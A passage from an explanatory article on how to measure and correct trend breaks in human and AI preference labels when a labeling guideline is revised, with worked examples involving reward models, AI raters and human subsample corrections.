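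A bridge covers only the pairs that people labeled. To estimate the effect of a revision on other pairs, a developer can train one reward model on the old-guideline labels and another on the new ones, then score the same responses with both. The pairs on which the two models disagree most are also good candidates for human review, since they may reveal a sentence in the guideline that raters are reading too broadly.

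Scores from the old and new reward models are not comparable. Adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, so each model's zero is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set theirs so that responses written by labelers averaged zero. Two models with the same zero can still differ in spread, because consistent labels produce larger gaps between scores than noisy ones. A higher average score for cautious responses in the new model may therefore mean only that raters found the new guideline easier to apply.

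Counting which response wins can be just as misleading. In the simplest version of the bank, the caution weight is 0.16 under the old guideline and 0.405 under the new one. Both reward models would score the cautious response higher in every pair, so it would win 100 percent of the time under each guideline and the break would not appear in the count. Averaging the predicted probabilities gives the correct figures of 54 percent under the old guideline and 60 percent under the new one.

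The same arithmetic applies to the chatbot because training pushes it toward responses with higher scores. Even a small weight on caution can make it cautious much more than 54 percent of the time. Developers limit this effect, for example with the penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used to keep InstructGPT close to its starting point. Still, a 6-point break in the labels doesn't imply a 6-point change in the chatbot's behavior.

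Reward models also learn the habits of particular raters. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of held-out labelers with 69.6 percent. If different people produced the old and new labels, part of the disagreement between the reward models trained on them will come from the change of people. Random variation in training adds more disagreement. If the old and new models disagree on 20 percent of unlabeled pairs, and two models trained on separate halves of the old labels disagree on 15 percent, most of the 20 percent is probably not due to the guideline change.

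A better approach for a small bank is to fit one model to both sets of labels, with a separate adjustment to each trait's weight for the new guideline. The adjustments directly estimate what the revision changed, and the model uses all the data to estimate everything else. This approach depends on measuring the traits well. When Mu and colleagues had language models of four sizes judge whether statements about a response were true, average accuracy ranged from 44 percent for the smallest to 94 percent for the largest. Random errors in such judgments usually make a trait's weight look smaller than it is.

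No reward model can recover the missing 2025 cell. A model trained on the 2026 labels under the new guideline predicts what the 2026 raters would choose, so applying it to the bank would return about 60 percent.

### AI raters and the old guideline

Keeping human raters on an old guideline is expensive, and they may find it hard to ignore a new one that their colleagues use. A developer can keep the old text in an AI rater's prompt for as long as it likes. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* shows that a guideline written for people can improve a model's labels on medical texts, and developers already do something similar for preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, gave its AI raters the human annotators' guideline. It removed the sentences about AI assistance and, for models that could not browse, those about web search.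 The raters also received up to eight labeled pairs as examples. Such examples belong in the archive too, since different ones could produce different labels.

Repeating the task costs little, and the labels barely change when the model and prompt stay the same. But changing the model can change the labels substantially. On the same 3,000 tweets, Reiter and colleagues found an average hate-speech rate of 18.6 percent with GPT-5.4 and 39.8 percent with GPT-4o-mini. Replacing one with the other would create a break of 21 points, more than three times the one in the running example. The Skywork team used different models in its early and final stages. A company that hosts a model may also withdraw it, so a developer that wants to keep using the same rater should choose a model with downloadable weights and store a copy.

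An AI rater may also interpret an old guideline in a new way. OpenAI warned that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how its ranking model interpreted the Model Spec. A model trained in 2026 could apply the 2026 meaning of "harmful" even with the 2025 guideline in its prompt.

A stored model can apply the old guideline to new items, but it can't detect a change in human judgments. If it labels the same 1,000 pairs under the same guideline every year, it will produce almost the same share each time, even if people's views change. Information about such a change has to come from people.

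The developer can combine the two by having people label a random part of the bank under the old guideline:

**corrected share = AI share on all pairs + (human share − AI share on the subsample)**

Suppose that in 2027 the AI rater chooses the cautious response in 61 percent of the 1,000 pairs. Human raters using the old guideline label 200 of them, chosen at random:

| | Human: cautious | Human: less cautious | Total |
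|---|---|---|---|
| AI: cautious | 98 | 22 | 120 |
| AI: less cautious | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

On these pairs, the human share is 56 percent and the AI share is 60 percent, so the correction is −4 points, which lowers the AI result from 61 to 57 percent. Without it, the developer would have compared the 2026 human result of 54 percent with the uncorrected 61 percent and reported a rise of 7 points instead of 3.

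If the labels are independent, the 1,000 AI labels add only about as much precision as 57 more human labels would. The corrected share has a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human labels alone. The gain is small because the AI and human labels differ on 36 of the 200 pairs. If they differed on only 10, five in each direction, the standard error would fall to 2.1 points, as precise as roughly 550 human labels. That level of agreement may not be possible for preferences, because people often disagree with their own earlier choices.

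The subsample also has to be large enough to make the correction precise. Reiter and colleagues cite research by Merlo and colleagues, who needed people to review 6 to 16 percent of AI judgments about search relevance to estimate the error in those judgments with 95 percent confidence. In a bank of 1,000 pairs, that would be 60 to 160 human labels. At the rate of disagreement in the table, even 160 labels would leave the correction with a standard error of about 3.3 points, which is too large to detect a 3-point change in the trend.

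The correction is most valuable when the model changes. Suppose a replacement model in 2028 chooses the cautious response in 72 percent of the bank. On a new subsample of 200 pairs, it chooses caution in 71 percent and people do so in 57 percent, a difference of 14 points, so the corrected share is 72 − 14 = 58 percent. The raw AI figures would show a rise of 11 points, but the corrected rise is 1 point, well within the margin of error. The developer needs a new correction for each model and each round, because the old correction of −4 would have left the 2028 figure 10 points too high.

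The raters who supply these labels may come to differ from everyone else if the same few stay on the old guideline for years. It is safer to draw a new group at random from the production workforce each year, give them the archived training and have them label the subsample before they return to their usual work.
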